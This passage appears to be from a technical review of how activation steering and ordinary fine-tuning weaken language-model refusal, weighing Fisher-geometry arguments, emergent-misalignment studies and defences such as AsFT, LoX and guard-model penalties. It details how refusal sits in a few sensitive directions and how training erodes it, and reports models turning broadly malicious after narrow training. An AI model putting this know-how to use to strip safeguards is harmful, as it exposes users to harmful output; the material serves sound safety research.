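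These experiments compute a new step for every prompt, whereas ordinary steering reuses one vector. Picozzi also computed a shared vector from four prompts, using the average of G over four others to limit side effects. Applied to eight new prompts, this vector moved the average preference in the intended direction in all 24 settings and disturbed the reference texts about three to six times less than a plain gradient vector. But the smallest average gain was 0.013 in log-odds, which would raise a probability from 50% to 50.3%.

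Picozzi's work covers a form of sycophancy, but it compares the probabilities of prepared continuations and doesn't examine replies the model writes itself. The capital-city test measures accuracy, not honesty, and Picozzi didn't test refusal.

Wang and colleagues tested none of the three behaviours. Their method, also called FishBack, steered GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B to change verb endings, for example from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". They compared it with five other methods:

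- CAA adds the difference between two average activations, the same construction as the usual refusal direction.
- ActAdd uses the difference between a single pair of prompts.
- ITI uses probes.
- ReFT learns a change to the activations.
- Representation Surgery fits a linear transformation.

They adjusted each method until the desired ending reached a set probability, then measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens had changed. The table shows the median change under each method divided by the change under FishBack. For the two larger models, it covers only early and middle layers.

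| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Plain gradient | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The improvement is modest, and CAA still did less damage in about three out of ten cases. Each comparison includes only cases where both methods reached the target. On Qwen3-8B, the plain gradient reached 23% to 36% of its targets, compared with 68% to 75% for FishBack, so the last row covers an unusual subset of cases.

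FishBack also modifies G⁻¹q before using it, because that direction can have so small a component along q that reaching the target would take impractically long steps. It fixes the direction's cosine with q at 0.3 in GPT-2 and 0.5 in the larger models, where the uncapped solution had median cosines of 0.68 to 0.87. The experiment therefore tests a variant of the theory's best step, which may partly explain why the savings are smaller than Picozzi's.

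Wang and colleagues argue that testing three verb endings is enough, because they prove that, for the same shift in any concept, the plain step disturbs the model's predictions at least as much as the corrected one. But the proof assumes small steps and measures disturbance only in the next token. Refusal plays out over a whole reply, and experimenters usually induce it with large steps, so the proof can't replace a test on refusal.

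### Strength, layer and prompt

Steering often damages fluency. This may be because, under the small-step formula, doubling the strength doubles the gain in log-odds but quadruples the disturbance. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 replies from Qwen3.5-27B passed a coherence threshold at strength 1. At strength 3, where the predicted disturbance is nine times larger, 20% passed, and at strength 5, 1% did. Weaker steering may not change the behaviour at all. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49 for steering, compared with about 88 for asking for the behaviour in the prompt.

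A vector that works at one layer can fail at the next because G changes between them. Suppose G is diag(100, 1) just after some layer, and the layer turns an activation (a, b) into (a + 0.5b, b). Adding the vector v = (0, 1) after the layer gives ½vᵀGv = 0.5. If we add it before the layer, the layer turns it into (0.5, 1), which gives 13. Wang and colleagues found that J matters in practice too. When they used H without J at earlier layers, they got no reliable improvement over the plain gradient.

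The benefit of the correction also depends on depth. About three quarters of the way through the two larger models, FishBack's advantage over the plain gradient was no longer significant. The ratio of the largest to the smallest retained eigenvalue was threefold lower there than in the early layers in Llama, and fortyfold lower in Qwen, so there was less unevenness to correct.

Steering results also vary between prompts, and a vector sometimes has the opposite of its intended effect. This is because the gain from a fixed vector v is q·v, and q differs between prompts. If the angle between q and v exceeds 90 degrees on some prompt, adding v lowers the quantity it is supposed to raise. A truth probe can detect falsehoods but steer poorly, because the direction that separates true statements from false ones may be nearly perpendicular to q.

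A step that disturbs a harmful prompt as little as possible can still cause over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless prompts, because the calculation may not have included those prompts. Averaging G over harmless prompts, as Picozzi did with reference prompts, would account for that side effect.

### Where the small-step approximation stops

At larger strengths, even the target behaviour can stop responding as expected. Suppose a model starts its reply with "Sure", "Sorry" or "harm", and a refusal vector raises their scores by 0, 1 and 2 respectively per unit of strength. The table compares the true KL divergence with the estimate from the Fisher matrix at strength 0.

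| Strength | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "harm" | True KL | Small-step estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 83.7% | 13.8% | 2.5% | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% | 4.9 | 1.5 |

As steering strength increases, the vector first makes an apology more likely, then replaces it with a word that can't begin a sensible refusal. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that this rise and fall is typical in a simplified model, and its experiments on eleven language models support the result. Only the tokens that the vector favours most keep becoming more likely. The best strength also varies with the context, so no fixed strength is best everywhere.

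In this example the scores rise linearly, so all the error comes from converting them into probabilities. In a real network, the layers after the intervention also make the scores curve, which is another source of error. Picozzi calculated the next term in the approximation, which grows with the cube of the step size. Leaving out the curvature of the layers made the average error in that term about 20 times larger, though the check covered only four prompts in one small model.

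The formula also gives the same value for δ and −δ. Yet *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that pushing Qwen2.5-7B towards extreme personas made its text incoherent sooner than pushing it towards neutral ones. The two experiments used different system prompts, so G may have differed before steering began. If it didn't, the asymmetry must come from terms the formula leaves out.

Large changes in refusal take steps well beyond the range where the formula is accurate. Raising a model's refusal rate from 1% to 99% requires a change of 9.2 in log-odds, while the largest gain in Picozzi's experiments with repeated steps was 0.4. For the change from 1% to 99%, the Fisher information at the starting point gives a KL divergence of 0.42 for the refusal decision alone, but the true value is 4.5.

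The direction of the corrected step seems to stay accurate at larger step sizes than the estimate of its cost does. In small artificial models, Wang and colleagues took steps that were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the limit within which their proof guarantees an accurate cost estimate, and the cosine between their direction and the true optimum was still at least 0.997. However, that limit is very cautious because it depends on the smallest eigenvalue in use. In Picozzi's language models, the measured saving fell from 92% of the predicted saving to 86% when the steps were three times larger, and to 76% when they were ten times larger.

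Recomputing G along the way helps with larger changes. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) replaced single words in messages to a bank's chatbot and summed the Fisher length along the straight path between the old and new inputs. In Qwen3-0.6B, this length had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the change in output, compared with 0.21 for ordinary distance. Picozzi likewise recomputed the steering direction after every small step, and the total disturbance along the path was 11 to 127 times lower than with plain gradient steps. Ordinary steering adds one fixed vector at full strength. G at the starting point can suggest a good direction for that vector, but it poorly predicts how much damage the step will do.

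## How fine-tuning reaches the sensitive directions

Someone who steers a model chooses the direction of the change, while in fine-tuning the direction depends on the training data. Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as school maths, often weakens refusal. If refusal depends on a few weight directions out of billions, these updates must move the weights along those sensitive directions far more often than chance would allow.

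### What chance predicts

Take a step of length 1 in a random direction through a weight space with n dimensions. The squared coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same expected size, so each is 1/n on average, and a subspace with d dimensions receives d/n. For 20 sensitive directions in a model with 7 billion weights, that is

20 / 7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000000029

or about three billionths of the squared length. If those 20 directions were equally stiff and all the others perfectly flat, a random step would have to be about 18,700 times as long as a step within the subspace to do the same damage. A lucky hit is very unlikely, since the share typically varies by only about a third.

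Springer and colleagues prove a more general result. On average, a random step of length η causes a loss of alignment of about

η² Tr(F) / 2n

where Tr(F) is the sum of the eigenvalues of the safety Fisher. Because only the sum matters, concentration makes no difference here. One eigenvalue of 1,000 is as dangerous to a random update as a thousand eigenvalues of 1.

Real updates aren't random, because they come from gradients on actual text, and texts on different subjects share grammar, common words and a chat format. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) measured how far updates to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct depart from chance. Nadaf took the log-probability of harmful answers minus that of acceptable answers to the same questions, and compared the gradient of this margin with the first training step on several kinds of unrelated text. The cosine was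 0.019 for insecure code and 0.0000029 for a random direction. Only 0.04% of the insecure-code step's squared length therefore lies along the gradient, but that is over 40 million times the share for the random direction.

Harmless chat gave a cosine of 0.023, slightly higher than insecure code did. A version of the insecure code that kept its tokens but broke the link between prompts and answers reached 0.032. Much of the overlap therefore seems to come from something common to all text. The gradient of the margin need not be a stiff direction, but the result shows that d/n is a very poor guide to real training.

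### A path that bends

Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can reach the sensitive directions even if it starts at right angles to them. Let F be the safety Fisher at the aligned weights θ*, P the projection onto its top d eigenvectors, and g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. The matrix ∇g, which describes how g changes as the weights move, is the Hessian of that loss. Their theory requires three conditions:

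1. Low-rank sensitivity: the top d eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. Initial orthogonality: the gradient hardly points into the sensitive subspace, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. Curvature coupling: the gradient turns towards that subspace as training proceeds, so ‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ.

They treat training as continuous motion with velocity −g, so the time t corresponds roughly to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. As the weights move, the velocity itself changes at the rate ∇g g. The path is therefore

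θ(t) − θ* = −tg + (t²/2) ∇g g + …

Under the second condition, the first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive subspace. The second term moves the weights into that subspace by a distance proportional to t². The loss of alignment grows with the square of that distance, so it grows as t⁴.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Refusal depends on a, with a Fisher sensitivity of 100, and not on b. The fine-tuning loss is −b − 0.01ab, and both weights start at 0. At first, raising b lowers the loss and changing a does nothing, so the first step leaves refusal alone. Once b has risen, raising a lowers the loss too. For small t, b is about t and a is about 0.005t², which gives a KL divergence on harmful prompts of

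½ × 100 × (0.005t²)² = 0.00125t⁴

The fourth-power law 0.00125t⁴ gives 0.00125 at t = 1, 0.02 at t = 2 and 0.32 at t = 4. Springer and colleagues use the fourth power to explain why refusal often seems to collapse suddenly. Because the law predicts a slow start and then a steep rise, a gradient that already pointed into the sensitive subspace would better explain damage in the very first steps.

### Checking the fourth-power law

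The corollary that combines the paper's two main theorems counts the curvature twice. It puts a lower bound on the loss proportional to λγ²t⁴, but γ already includes the curvature through the F^½ in its definition. In the two-weight example, F^½ is 10 along a and ∇g g is 0.01, so γ is 0.1. The loss is then γ²t⁴/8, which equals the 0.00125t⁴ found above, and multiplying by λ again would make it a hundred times too large. The proof in the appendix gives γ²t⁴ without the extra factor. The error doesn't affect the power of t, but it matters for comparisons between models. With the same turning of the gradient, a model ten times as stiff would lose ten times as much alignment, not the hundred times that the corollary implies.

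The theorem about drift has a similar slip. It states that the Fisher-weighted distance moved into the sensitive subspace is at least

(γ/2)t² − εt − O(t³)

The bound is negative, and so guarantees nothing, until the curvature term overtakes the first-order term. The main text puts this crossover at t = 2ε/γ, but that formula weights only one of the two terms by the Fisher matrix. The appendix replaces ε with √λ_max ε, where λ_max is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which moves the crossover to 2√λ_max ε/γ. If the gradient in the two-weight example also had an initial component of 0.001 along a, the crossover would be at t = 0.2, where 0.001t equals 0.005t². The appendix's formula gives this value, while the main text's gives 0.02.

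The proof has a more serious gap in the step that converts distance into loss. This step ignores errors proportional to the cube of the total distance travelled, and that distance is proportional to t. For short times t³ is larger than t⁴, so the proof as written doesn't guarantee fourth-power growth. The exponent can still be justified if the initial direction is perfectly flat for safety, because a cubic term would then make the KL divergence negative on one side of the starting point, which is impossible. But the model's outputs can curve even while its weights move in a straight line. That adds another contribution proportional to t⁴, which could increase the damage or cancel it.

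The sensitive subspace can also rotate during training. Springer and colleagues allow for this with a correction of ρt², which has the same power of t as the drift. Their bound then requires γ > 2ρ, although they state only γ > ρ. Their estimate of the rotation is weak when the sensitivity spectrum has no clear gap, because it divides by the difference between the last eigenvalue inside the subspace and the first one outside.

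The loss of alignment, which they describe as structurally inevitable, is inevitable only for models and tasks that meet the conditions with a large enough γ. Nobody seems to have measured γ in a language model.

### Seven datasets and an overlap score

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. Three were ordinary: dialogue summaries, random Alpaca instructions and maths problems. A fourth contained harmless Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. The other three contained risky financial advice, bad medical advice and openly harmful answers. A language model then scored the fine-tuned models' replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

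| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Selected Alpaca | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
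| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The paper says that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the Llama scores with LoRA are slightly lower than before fine-tuning. In Qwen with LoRA, maths problems did more damage than the selected Alpaca examples, so the ordinary datasets don't form a clearly safer group there either.

To test the geometry, they computed an overlap score for each fine-tuned model. They took the weight change δ in each matrix, compressed it to 4,096 numbers by a random projection, and calculated

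δᵀFδ

with F estimated in the same compressed space from 100 safe answers. This is twice the small-step estimate of the loss of alignment. With full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets had overlap patterns similar to those of the openly harmful one, and the ordinary datasets scored substantially lower.

The selected Alpaca examples were an exception. Their overlap didn't clearly differ from that of ordinary data, yet full fine-tuning on them raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random Alpaca examples. This is a problem for the theory, which is supposed to explain why harmless data breaks safety, because these were the most damaging harmless examples in the Llama experiment. The bad-advice datasets are much easier to explain, since their answers are themselves harmful. Springer and colleagues attribute the Alpaca result to noise from the random projection or the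 variety of the data. Maths training is a second problem, because it raised Qwen's score to 3.42 despite its low overlap.

With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness. The paper suggests that LoRA may add new dominant directions to the weights, which would make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide, or that its restricted updates may strengthen the curvature effect. It tested neither explanation.

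Even where the score works, it doesn't test the curvature claim. It uses the total weight change and a fixed Fisher matrix, so it can't show whether the gradient pointed into the sensitive subspace from the start or began at right angles to it and turned. A high score supports only the idea that movement along stiff directions does damage. The score also rises with the square of the update's length, and it is the same for δ and −δ, although one might weaken refusal and the other strengthen it.

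A direct test looks feasible. Springer and colleagues say that computing the second-order curvature takes too much compute to be practical, but their third condition needs only the product ∇g g, which can be estimated with the two-gradient shortcut for Hessian products. They could then compress the result and compare it with the top safety directions, as they did for δ. Another test, which needs less compute, is to record the loss of alignment after each early step and plot it against training time on logarithmic axes. A slope near 2 would suggest a direct path, and a slope near 4 would suggest a bent one.

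### Conflict, stiffness and reversion

The best-known rival explanation is gradient conflict. If gₛ is the gradient of the loss on safety data and Hₛ the Hessian of that loss, a weight change δ alters the loss by about

gₛ·δ + ½δᵀHₛδ

Fine-tuning moves the weights by roughly −tg, so the first term raises the safety loss when gₛ and g point in broadly opposite directions. Springer and colleagues exclude this term by assuming the aligned model is already perfect at the skill, which makes gₛ zero. No real model is perfect, so all three explanations can apply at once, though they differ in how fast the damage grows at first.

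| Explanation | What it requires | Early growth of the safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient conflict | The safety gradient opposes the fine-tuning gradient | t |
| Direct overlap | The fine-tuning gradient has a part along stiff safety directions | t² |
| Curvature coupling | The fine-tuning gradient turns towards those directions | t⁴ |

Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on low-conflict data also breaks safety, so conflict can't be the whole explanation. They attribute the failure to a disrupted link between recognising harm and refusing.

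*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* reports an experiment on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the model on mixtures of new data and pretraining data, then trained it on pretraining data alone and watched the fine-tuned behaviour fade. At each step, they calculated how much of the change in the fine-tuning loss came from the slope and how much from the curvature. The curvature term contributed more when the mixture had a larger share of new data. The added curvature was specifically along the direction of the updates that undid the fine-tuning.

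They conclude that curvature can erase a behaviour even when the gradients don't conflict. This supports direct overlap with stiff directions but not the bending path, because the curvature here is that of the loss on the old behaviour, whereas Springer's ∇g is the curvature of the new task's loss. The model is also about a hundred times smaller than the chat models discussed so far, and the study concerns fine-tuned behaviour in general.

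Neither kind of curvature explains why harmless training so often makes a model less safe rather than safer. Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, propose an explanation based on the order of training. They argue that the long early phases of training establish a model's dominant behaviour and alignment moves it only a short way from there, so later training tends to pull it back. They use the model's training history to define a reversion direction in its activations. The cosine between this direction and the shift in activations was 0.43 after the first update of further training and 0.65 by the twentieth, which means the share of the shift's squared length along this direction rose from 18% to 42%.

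All 24 of Poppi and Lukas's measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. That threshold is easy to exceed, because activations vary far more along some directions than others, and almost any real shift will tend to lie along those. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 99% of random directions have a cosine below about 0.04. Better evidence comes from blocking movement along the reversion direction, which reduced the rate of harmful replies after 100 steps from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on the new task. Poppi and Lukas don't claim that this is the only direction relevant to safety, or that they observed the dominant behaviour directly.

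A cosine of 0.43 after one update suggests direct overlap with the sensitive directions more than a path that starts at right angles to them, though the path may also bend somewhat, since the cosine rises later. The comparison is only approximate because a weight update perpendicular to every stiff safety direction could still shift the activations, and nobody has shown that the reversion direction is stiff.

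### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also make a model actively malicious. Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. According to Nadaf, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. This spread from narrow harmful data to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues also produced it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of giving it examples to copy (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

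Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals, though a single score can easily mix the two. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. They excluded test questions from the same domain as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no emergent misalignment. The content of the answers therefore matters far more for emergent misalignment than for refusal, which fine-tuning on harmless answers can weaken. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways, which is hard to explain if they all moved by the same amount along one direction.

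Soligo and colleagues (2025) argued that fine-tuning on different datasets misaligns models along a shared direction. They subtracted the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones, and the resulting directions had cosines mostly above 0.8 across models trained on different datasets. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with more varied data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Format accounts for part of the difference. When they rewrote the medical advice as computer code without changing its content, the cosine between the old and new directions in a Qwen model was only 0.46.

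In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. If all emergent misalignment shared one direction, both removals should have lowered the rate. The 2025 result seems to hold only for datasets that share an advice or chat format.

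Li and colleagues see the effect as ordinary generalisation. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They picked the best layer for each combination and averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts. If they calculated the correlation across groups, the averaging will have strengthened it. A correlation of −0.32 for single prompts can become −0.83 for groups of 20. Still, the pattern was almost absent in the original models and in models merely instructed to behave badly.

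A model fine-tuned only on bad medical advice can learn to be bad in general. Soligo and colleagues argued that this happens because the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one. Differences in gradient size could explain why. Suppose one weight direction makes all advice worse and raises the log-odds of bad medical advice by 5 per unit of length, while another affects only medical advice and raises them by 2. Gradient descent moves along each direction in proportion to its slope, so the initial gain from each is proportional to the slope squared. The general direction therefore supplies 25/29, or 86%, of that gain, and the model becomes broadly misaligned.

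*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) offers some support for this idea. In its experiments on artificial data, misalignment spread further across domains for tasks that the aligned model had learned well. One explanation the paper offers is that well-learned tasks rely on computations that many domains share. A weight direction that affects a shared computation would then be steep for all of those domains.

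In a rare measurement of steepness in the weights, Nadaf built eight weight directions from the updates of three models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Their total curvature was 6.9 times that of a random set, and each was stiffer than its random counterpart. The curvature was also concentrated in fewer directions, effectively 3.6 compared with 7.1 for the random set. None of the eight directions was flat to second order. However, any kind of fine-tuning probably tends to move the weights along stiff directions, so directions built from harmless fine-tuning would be a fairer control than random ones. A factor of seven is also modest compared with sensitivity spectra that span several powers of ten.

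Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf found a subspace of the model's activations that separated reckless from cautious speakers in four domains. Removing it throughout training on bad advice cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, so removing the subspace may have prevented it from learning any bad behaviour.

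Blocking the same subspace in the weight gradients barely changed the rate, which was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it. This isn't surprising, because the block covered only the matrices that write to the residual stream, and later layers can turn changes in other directions into movement along the blocked ones. The two experiments also trained different sets of matrices, so they aren't exactly comparable. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat an activation direction as the weight direction that fine-tuning follows.

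Some of the evidence on emergent misalignment is fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples could undo the effect almost immediately, but most of this rapid recovery turned out to depend on differences in answer length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of the change.

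Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, proposes that emergent misalignment is an erosion of earlier alignment, an explanation close to the reversion account. Giordani found that training on insecure code caused internal changes that opposed alignment, and that insecure code and misaligned answers activated a shared dimension. If erosion were the full explanation, harmless training that weakens alignment should also produce malicious answers. The controls from Domingues and colleagues are only weak evidence against erosion as the full explanation, because their fairly gentle training may not have eroded much alignment.

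### Harmless and harmful data

In principle, the first-order overlap distinguishes harmful from harmless fine-tuning. In the one-parameter model of refusal, where p is the probability of refusing, training the model to comply with harmful requests means minimising −log(1 − p), and the gradient of this loss with respect to θ is p. If the model refuses 99% of the time, the gradient is 0.99 and acts directly on the parameter that controls refusal. Harmless data contains no harmful requests, so training on it can change θ only through whatever its prompts have in common with harmful requests.

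In the earlier two-weight example, suppose harmful training starts with a gradient of 0.05 along a. The KL divergence is then ½ × 100 × (0.05t)² = 0.125t², compared with 0.00125t⁴ for the harmless task. Harmful training does 100 times as much damage at t = 1 but only about six times as much at t = 4. A long harmless fine-tuning run could therefore do as much damage as a short harmful one.

The results from Springer and colleagues roughly fit this, since the openly harmful answers did the most damage in all four columns of their table. Nadaf's first-step cosines don't fit, because harmless chat overlapped with the misalignment margin slightly more than insecure code did. When only the framing of the same code changed, the insecure version pushed the margin harder than the educational one, but the difference was about 7% of the effect they shared.

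That common part may hide the difference that matters for safety. In another of Nadaf's experiments, training on bad advice from four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 nats (units of natural logarithm), and training on harmless data of the same size and variety raised it by 115. Yet the model trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the model trained on harmless data. Most of the change in log-probability evidently did not affect the choice between good and bad answers. A useful measure of overlap would have to subtract this general change, or divide by it as the ratio of safety to general sensitivity does.

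In Nadaf's data, the size of the first-step effect on each question also predicted how far its margin would move during training, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, and the relationship was almost the same at step 20 as at step 375. If curvature gradually turned the updates towards misalignment, the first step should predict later movement less well as training went on. The stable relationship therefore favours direct overlap, but the prediction also worked for the educational code, so it mostly reflects how easily each question's margin moves. The evidence comes from one model trained with LoRA, and it would not reveal a turn within the first 20 steps.

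## Protecting safety during ordinary fine-tuning

A developer who fine-tunes a chat model usually wants to keep its safeguards. Because the developer controls the training, they can restrict how the weights move or repair the model afterwards. Several methods do this by protecting particular directions, so each assumes that those directions matter for safety. A method's success doesn't prove its assumption, because it may work by making the whole update smaller.

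### Along the alignment direction and across it

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far they could move a model's weights in two directions before it became unsafe. One was the direction of the alignment update, and the other, almost perpendicular to it, came from harmful fine-tuning. Llama-2's weights could move 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the harmful one, Qwen-2's 44 times and Gemma-2's 67 times. If both directions have the same scale and damage grows with the square of the step, the harmful direction is about 170 to 4,500 times as stiff as the alignment direction.

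The cosine between the harmful fine-tuning update and the alignment update was close to zero. It would have been clearly negative if harmful fine-tuning worked by reversing alignment. This is evidence against the idea that the alignment direction is the stiff one. Training can move weights a long way along fairly flat directions, so the alignment update need not follow a stiff direction.

However, the measure takes the longest tolerated step either forwards or backwards, so a direction could score as tolerant even if a step backwards along it is dangerous. For example, moving forwards along the alignment update should strengthen refusal, but moving back by the whole update gives the base model, which has no such safeguards. The harmful direction is also a special case, because it came from training the model to misbehave. Nearly every direction is perpendicular to the alignment update, and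 most random ones are harmless over a fair distance. The evidence therefore shows only that some directions perpendicular to the update are very stiff.

AsFT nevertheless penalises all of them. If d is the alignment update and ΔW the change during fine-tuning, the training loss becomes

L = L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖², where C = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ

The matrix C keeps only the part of the change that lies along d. Here d must be a single long vector, because if d were an invertible square matrix, C would be the identity and the penalty would be zero. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the penalty leaves one of 16.8 million directions free, which is nearly the same as penalising the whole update.

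That may explain why the models stayed harmful when Yang and colleagues penalised only movement along d, a result they offer as support for their choice of direction. But that penalty restricts almost nothing, so it would have failed for any single direction. A fairer control would leave one random direction free and penalise the rest.

The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 examples from AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic. With no harmful examples in the data, the model gave harmful replies to 2.4% of malicious requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.6% with AsFT. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, the rates were 46.8% and 6.0%, and accuracy fell by one point. Lisa, a method that combines safety data with a penalty on distance from the starting weights, reduced the rate only to 20.0%. AsFT may therefore do more than limit how far the weights move,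 though the two methods also differ in other ways.

AsFT did much worse in some tests by other researchers. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, fine-tuned four models on school maths with 10% harmful examples. AsFT reduced the rate of unsafe replies from 71% to 9% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 63% to 2% in Llama-3.2-1B. It made almost no difference in Gemma-2-9B, and in Llama-3.1-8B the rate rose from 81% to 98%. Researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, but such uneven results are a problem for a method that is supposed to exploit a general property of weight space.

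Another comparison suggests that the choice of direction may matter less than it seems. Safe LoRA projects finished updates onto the alignment update, while SaLoRA keeps new features at right angles to the model's original safety features. Bach and colleagues tested both on Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on Dolly, a set of human-written instructions and answers. Without protection, the model gave harmful replies to 25.5% of requests. Safe LoRA cut this to 11.0% and SaLoRA to 8.1%. Both methods helped, even though Safe LoRA keeps updates close to a supposed safety subspace and SaLoRA keeps them away from one. They aren't exact opposites, because they define safety differently. Lee and colleagues' finding that shrinking a harmful update works as well as projecting it could explain why both help.

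### Moving away from the edge

If movement along the alignment direction is safe, a developer can go further along it before releasing the model. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, do this without any training. They split the alignment update ΔW for each matrix into rank-one pieces and enlarge the k largest:

W = W_base + ΔW + α Proj_k(ΔW)

To choose k, they rebuilt the aligned model by adding only the leading pieces to the base model. In their Llama-2-7B model, six pieces per matrix brought the attack success rate to within one percentage point of the aligned model's. This is further evidence that refusal is concentrated. With α = 1.25, these six pieces become 2.25 times their original size.

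After fine-tuning on Dolly, the model answered 52% of harmful requests without LoX and 7% with it. LoX also reduced the rate from 32% to 9% after training on Alpaca instructions, and from 11% to zero after training on school maths. It lowered accuracy on the maths task by only 0.6 points. LoX helped Mistral-7B much less, reducing the rate after Alpaca training from 69% to 66%. Perin and colleagues had to use a smaller α for Mistral because larger values produced nonsense.

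The LoX paper attributes the protection to a move from a narrow valley in weight space to a flatter area, where refusal survives small changes to the weights. But LoX could make the area look flatter without making refusal less sensitive to those changes. Suppose alignment raises the log-odds of refusing from 0 to 4, and fine-tuning on ordinary data then lowers them by 5. The refusal rate falls from 98% to 27%. If LoX first raises the log-odds to 9, the same fine-tuning leaves them at 4, and the model still refuses 98% of the time. Fine-tuning lowers the log-odds equally in both cases, but the second model starts further from the point where refusal fails. A plot of refusal rates looks flat around that starting point because the model already refuses nearly every request.

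This would also explain why protection weakens with heavier training. Perin and colleagues trained for up to six epochs (passes through the data) and tried higher learning rates. For the most helpful Dolly model from each set of runs, the attack success rate was 60% without LoX and 33% with it. At the highest learning rate on the maths data, LoX gave no benefit after one or six epochs and did worse than no defence after two.

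### A guard model that stopped working

Companies also use guard models, which check requests before another model acts on them. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. One of them, IBM's Granite Guardian, refused 85% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards. The researchers argue that guard models are unusually fragile because they rely on a few highly specialised directions.

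The test looked for keywords and used only 20 prompts, so 85% means 17 refusals. The fine-tuned model's outputs were all ambiguous, neither refusing nor complying. In the last layer examined, the distance between harmful and harmless prompts was zero, and so was the cosine between the old and new activations. All-zero activations would produce this pattern. A numerical failure that broke the whole model could therefore explain the collapse, in which case the experiment would show little about safety directions. The other guard models didn't collapse this way. WildGuard's refusals fell from 35% to 5%, while LlamaGuard's rose from 5% to 15%.

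The proposed defence penalises changes in the activations on a small set of harmful and harmless prompts:

L_safe = Σ ‖F̂ ⊙ Uᵀ(h_new − h_old)‖²

The sum runs over several layers, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. U contains 32 directions per layer, chosen mainly to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and F̂ gives each direction a weight. The directions stay fixed, but the method re-estimates their weights every 50 steps. It also strengthens the penalty when the task and safety gradients conflict.

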